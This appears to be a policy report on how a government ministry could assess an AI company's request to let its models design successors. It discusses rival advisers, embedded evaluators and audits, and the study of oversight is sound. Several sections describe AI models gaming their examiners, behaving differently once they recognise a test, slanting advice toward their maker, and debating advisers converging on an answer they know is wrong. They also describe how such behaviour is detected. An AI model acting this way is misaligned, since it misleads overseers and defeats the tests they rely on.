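In one pair, the flawed version left certain failures out of the results. The model called this omission a red flag when the original came first, but praised it as a perfect solution when the flawed version came first. In other cases, models preferred a flawed design because it was more detailed, followed common practice, or openly disclosed its flaw. An official might well make the same mistakes.

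A ministry would usually have only one design to judge, with no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 rated each design separately, it rated the original higher than the flawed version only 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ebadian and colleagues therefore think the main scores overstate how well models would judge real proposals, which may also have several flaws.

The scores may also be too low. The benchmark leaves out pairs that some models found easy, and human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear and serious flaw. Models also did much better when the question was more specific. Telling them that one design had a flaw helped, and naming the type of flaw helped more. A ministry could therefore ask about each common type of flaw separately, for example whether the successors might have seen the test answers during training.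 It should also include some sound designs, because a model that always expects a flaw may invent one.

Letting a model reason for longer also helped, but it did not make up for using a weaker model. Opus 5 on its lowest reasoning setting did at least as well as most other models on their highest. This is awkward for the ministry, because the best checker available may be the applicant's own model.

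This resembles Greenblatt's test with unpublished research, and it shows how quickly such tests stop being useful. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method. A ministry that wants a test of this kind has to keep the answer secret until the test is needed, and can't expect to use it many times.

### Pleasing the examiner

A good score may show only that a model has learned what its examiners like, such as confident forecasts and tidy options. According to Greenblatt, this could happen if the model works out what tests people could set and aims to do well on them, or if training leaves it with habits that earn good scores in tests but fail in practice.

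To catch a model that is only trying to pass the tests, Greenblatt suggests trying to read its reasoning, or deceiving it about the tests and seeing whether its behaviour changes, even if that means building an entire fake world. Developers can also deliberately train the model with weaker reviewers. If it has learned to exploit its reviewers' blind spots, it should then do noticeably worse. But Greenblatt notes that in fields such as philosophy, examiners often can't get a more accurate answer just by spending more effort, so there may be no better reviewer to expose the difference.

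Developers can also detect part of the problem by holding back some tests. If a model's score rises from 70% to 90% on the tests they used to improve it, but only from 70% to 74% on the tests they held back, most of the gain came from learning the tests. This works only if the two sets reward different things. If the same officials mark both, a model that has learned their tastes will do well on both.

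A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than it would in real use.

### What the ministry could test in eight weeks

Some parts of the ministry's decision are much easier to test than others.

| What the ministry wants to know | What it could do in eight weeks | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Are the company's test results genuine? | Rerun the tests | Very little |
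| Were they the right tests? | Put known flaws into old test designs and see how many the adviser finds | Types of flaw that nobody thought of |
| Would officials notice misleading advice? | Have a team mislead them about events due within weeks | Whether a stronger model could do it better |
| Will the successors speed up research fivefold within a year? | Score the adviser on short-range forecasts about AI, and time the successors on small projects | Whether either result holds for a whole year |
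| Will the successors stay reliable when nobody is watching closely? | Run a two-week trial on harmless work | Longer periods and higher stakes |
| Would a year's delay leave the country safer? | Test the adviser on similar choices in simulations | Nearly everything |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No test applies | The whole question |

The forecasting test has to start in the first week because the outcomes will take time to become known. A hundred predictions would be enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If the adviser gives 90% to each of a hundred unrelated predictions and only 80 come true, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The same test couldn't confirm an estimate of one in a thousand, the sort of figure the ministry would most like to check.

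The ministry could also use Greenblatt's ratio to approve the plan in stages, each five times as long as the one before. A successful two-week trial would support a ten-week permit, and ten good weeks would support a fifty-week permit. Officials would need time after each stage to check the work, and the power to refuse the next permit. They would also have to keep the systems from designing successors in the early stages, since a dangerous successor could appear in the third week as easily as in the thirtieth. When officials later allowed the systems to design successors, they would be relying on a record that included no such work.

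## Can rival advisers and outside inspectors offset a biased supplier?

Officials with such a limited record would need help interpreting it, and the most capable adviser available would probably still be the company's own model. The company wants the permit, and its model may have learned to favour the company even if nobody intended that. Economists were studying advisers with a stake in the decision long before chatbots existed.

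### What a biased adviser leaves out

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and would prefer a somewhat different decision. The adviser reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more the decision-maker can learn.

Suppose the company's model can tell how much computing power the successors could use safely, on a scale from 0 to 100. The minister has no idea, so every value seems equally likely to her. She wants to set a cap at exactly the safe level, and the company wants it 10 points higher. If she believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each of them. She would learn to subtract 10, and the adviser would then add more. Exact figures can't survive this, but two vague reports can:

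> "below 30": the minister sets the cap at 15
>
> "above 30": the minister sets the cap at 65

The minister sets a cap of 15 if the adviser reports that the safe level is "below 30", and a cap of 65 if it reports "above 30". If the safe level is 20, the company wants a cap of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the adviser does best by truthfully reporting "below 30". If the safe level is 50, the company wants a cap of 60, so the adviser does better by reporting "above 30". The adviser never says anything false, but the minister sets a cap of 65 even when the safe level is 31.

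If the company wanted only 1 point more than the minister, the adviser could report up to seven different ranges. If it wanted 25 points more, she would learn nothing from the adviser's reports. This assumes she can't check what she hears, so any test her staff can rerun would improve her position.

A second adviser helps if its bias is opposite to the first's. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. Consulting both is always worthwhile if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. If the experts can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn everything they know. In an earlier version, Krishna and Morgan also conclude that consulting only extremists has no value.

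The minister also has to know roughly how biased her advisers are. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) finds that consulting one expert can be better than consulting two when the experts know only part of the truth and the decision-maker doesn't know whether they are moderately or extremely biased. So a ministry choosing a second adviser should consider what the adviser's maker stands to gain as well as how capable the adviser is. A competitor's model might help by recommending a lower cap, but not if it would recommend a cap of zero whatever the evidence.

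### A doctor and rival drug companies

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user can do almost as well with several biased advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser. No single adviser has to be on the user's side, but some weighted average of what the advisers want, after adding or subtracting a constant, has to come close to what the user wants.

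In one example, a doctor consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Each system favors better treatments but also its own company's drug. Suppose drug A would improve a patient's health by 6 points and drug B by 8, and each system counts a sale of its company's drug as worth 4 points.

| | Value of prescribing drug A | Value of prescribing drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6 | 8 |
| Company A's system | 10 | 8 |
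| Company B's system | 6 | 12 |
| Average of the two systems | 8 | 10 |

The average is always 2 points above the doctor's own value, so it ranks the drugs as she would.

Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe drug A because neither system has told her that drug B works better. If one did, she would switch and the patient would gain 2 points. Company A's system would lose 2 and company B's would gain 6, so their average gain would also be 2. Whenever the truth would help the patient, the average gain is positive, so at least one system gains by telling it. The doctor therefore can't stay misinformed once every system has settled on its best strategy. If the mix of the systems' interests matches the user's only to within an error ε, Collina and colleagues prove that the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser.

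The argument fails when every supplier gains from the same answer. Suppose the patient would gain 9 points from rest and only 6 from a pill. Both companies make the pill and split the sales, so each company's system adds 4 points to the pill's value, rating the pill at 10 and rest at 9. Neither system then has any reason to mention rest. A third company selling the same pill wouldn't help, but an adviser working for the insurer that pays for the pills might.

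AI companies could be in a similar position. They compete for customers, but they may all want governments to let AI systems design their successors. A competitor's adviser might readily explain why the applicant's safety tests were weak, but it would have little reason to suggest that no company should get a permit.

The theorem also assumes that all the advisers have the same information. A competitor's model hasn't seen the applicant's private test records, so the ministry would have to share them, which the applicant would resist. It further requires users to know how each adviser behaves and to draw the right conclusions from its advice. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and want methods that don't depend on such implausible behaviour.

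A ministry might be able to rely on just one adviser. In another version of the model, the user tests all the advisers and then uses only the one that leads to the best decisions on average. The same guarantee holds, because a supplier that would gain from a better-informed user can get chosen by offering a more helpful system. But the ministry would have to measure how good its decisions were with each adviser, which it usually can't do for hard-to-check questions.

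Collina and colleagues also tested whether the required mix of interests is likely to exist. They made 100 AI raters by rewording one instruction, then compared the raters' scores for 1,000 moral scenarios with scores from the original instruction. The best weighted combination of raters had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was over 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single rater on films, so officials shouldn't expect much from averaging their advisers' answers. To choose better weights, they would need questions whose answers they already know.

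In simulated competitions with up to six advisers, adding a second adviser to the first significantly improved results in most cases. This is encouraging for a ministry that can afford only one extra adviser, though the simulations involved at most nine possible actions.

### When superintelligent advisers debate

An adviser may care more about whether users accept its answer than about what they do. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models superintelligent advisers of this kind, which always know the right answer and care slightly about whether the user gets it right. The user adds up the evidence, ignoring that the advisers selected it.

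Even a mildly friendly adviser working alone may give the wrong answer if the user is hard to convince of the true one. Suppose the user gives the true answer a 10% chance of being right and a popular wrong answer 90%. With plausible figures for the strength of the evidence, one good argument might raise the user's estimate for the true answer to 27%. The user would still choose the popular answer, so the adviser does better by recommending it. A second argument could raise the estimate to 55%, and the adviser would then do better by being honest. But an adviser that slightly prefers the user to be wrong could use a longer conversation to argue for the wrong answer.

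Sornwanee then adds rivals. The advisers answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. If they disagree, they argue for many rounds before the user chooses, and those who backed the chosen answer share the reward. With only two possible answers, the outcome depends on whether the number of advisers is even or odd:

| | Advisers slightly hostile, truth easier to argue for | Advisers slightly friendly, falsehood easier to argue for |
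|---|---|---|
| **Even number** | All give the right answer | All give the wrong answer |
| **Odd number** | All give the wrong answer | All give the right answer |

If an even number of advisers split equally, the side with the easier case wins. The advisers foresee this, so they all join that side from the start. With an odd number, one side always has a majority, so the quality of the evidence stops mattering. If the others have split equally, the last adviser can make either answer win, and chooses according to whether it wants the user to be right. The earlier advisers expect this and choose the same answer.

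A ministry shouldn't choose between two and three advisers on this basis, because it wouldn't know whether they were slightly friendly or slightly hostile, and real questions rarely have only two answers. The more useful lesson is that rival advisers can all give the same answer while knowing it is wrong. With no debate between them, officials would never hear the case for a different answer. Asking each adviser separately could reduce the incentive to match the others, though Sornwanee's theorems don't cover that case.

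### Three advisers with the same flaw

Honest rivals can also make the same mistake. Suppose three advisers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Now suppose half of each adviser's errors come from a flaw common to all three, such as a false claim in text they all learned from. All three are then wrong together on 5% of questions. On the rest, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its accuracy at 90%. The majority is now right only about 94.2% of the time.

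| Number of advisers | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if half the errors come from a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| A very large number | Almost 100% | 95% |

The difference is much larger when all three advisers agree. A unanimous answer is wrong about 1 time in 730 if their errors are independent, but about 1 time in 17 if they have the common flaw. Goldhaber hopes that advisers with shared standards of reasoning will help rival governments trust the same warning, but the governments could then also share the same mistake.

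Officials can estimate how much two advisers' errors overlap by giving both the same 1,000 questions with known answers. If each gets 100 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 10 questions. With the common flaw, they would both be wrong on about 53. The ministry could then choose the pair with the least overlap, even if one of them is slightly less accurate. But two advisers that make different mistakes about chemistry may still make the same mistake about AI systems that design their successors.

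### Rules that suppliers publish

Suppliers can make bias easier to detect by publishing how their models are supposed to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Finnveden recommends publishing documents like these so that people can see how AI systems decide what to communicate.

A company can easily publish rules for its model, and outsiders can then test whether the model follows them. Suppose a company promises that its model will judge the company as it would judge anyone else. Officials could write 200 applications and submit each one twice, once under the company's name and once under a competitor's. If the model recommends approving 70% of the applications under the company's name but only 50% of the same applications under the competitor's, it isn't following the rule.

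A model could pass this test and still favour AI companies in general, because changing the name doesn't affect that bias. It might also recognise that it is being tested. The company can change its own rules, so officials should keep a copy of the version that applied when they received the advice.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Much of the evidence a ministry needs stays inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model shortly before release will miss some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. In the eight-week example, the successors might design further systems without ever being released to the public.

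In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

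These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

Inspectors with more access have since disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A minister would want to know this, and might never learn it from the company's model.

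Anthropic told METR that it had redacted much of the evidence about the pace of its research because it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them, so a minister can tell where to ask for more.

OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of two of the pilots, given below, come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

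| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| **Subject** | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or safeguards | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| **Access** | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
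| **Publication** | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | A public report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI is providing the computing power, devices and workspace.

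NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agrees that the pilots fall short of that promise.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for the ministry, because the successors would be internal models. But OpenAI has agreed that a safety committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. A government could demand similar confidential access before considering an application. It would need officials who could understand the findings and keep them secret, and a leak might help reckless developers catch up.

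Some critics doubt that invited inspectors can restrain a company at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

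SE Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's public disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, but publicly questioning a warning threshold is much easier than stopping a training run, which METR has no power to do. Inspectors who need a company's permission to enter its building also have a reason to avoid offending it. A law could give them a right of entry, but inspections would then be slower and more formal.

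Even inspectors with full access might not check whether a model gives its maker the benefit of the doubt in policy advice, which is the bias that matters most to a ministry. Transluce's work on deception and manipulation comes close, but a model can pass such tests and still have this bias.

### Audits, laws and a public agency

Finnveden's proposed independent audits would look for this kind of slant directly. Evaluators would publish how many of an AI system's statements were clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would use lie-detection methods, check whether the system contradicted itself when talking to different audiences, and compare how it answered similar questions that had different implications for its developer. Such a comparison could reveal, for example, that the system becomes more evasive or uses different sources when an answer could hurt the developer's business.

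These audits would cost far less than a mistaken approval, but somebody has to decide which statements are true, and auditors might have to classify most statements about strategy as debatable. Finnveden also suggests a test that could avoid this problem, which is to check whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. If officials who used the adviser got 52% right and similar officials without it got 60%, the adviser would probably be misleading them, even if every statement it made was true. Such experiments take time and need willing participants, so a ministry should run them before it has an application to decide.

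Finnveden also suggests banning payments to make someone else's AI system favour the payer. The main drawback is that the ban would be hard to enforce, since a company could disguise a payment as an investment or a research partnership. The ban would stop a drug company from paying an independent developer to favour its drugs, but it wouldn't affect a drug company that built its own system. It also wouldn't affect the company in the eight-week example, which doesn't need to pay anyone to favour it.

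Laws against false statements by AI systems could do more harm than good. Finnveden thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods might work if courts applied it fairly and set a high threshold for "blatant", but warns that governments could use such laws for political ends. An adviser that correctly predicts that a minister's policy will fail would be an obvious target. A public audit is safer because critics can dispute its findings without anyone having to stop giving advice.

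If opposition parties had access to strong AI advisers at about the same time as the government, ministers would find it harder to present a convenient answer as the only expert view. A party that can choose a different supplier may also expose errors by the government's adviser. Access to ordinary commercial models would cost little. Sharing a supplier's confidential test records would be riskier, because more people could leak them and politicians might quote only the parts that helped them. The government could limit this risk by showing the records to a few opposition members with security clearance, who could question the advisers directly.

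A non-partisan public agency could do several of these jobs. Finnveden insists that it should be non-partisan in practice and not only in name. With legal powers, it could enter companies uninvited and read what they redact from public reports. It could also run name-swapping tests on each new model and record which advisers make the same mistakes. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that controlled its budget or appointments could gradually push it to give advice that suited the government. It would also take years to build, so a ministry with eight weeks to decide could use it only if an earlier government had funded it.
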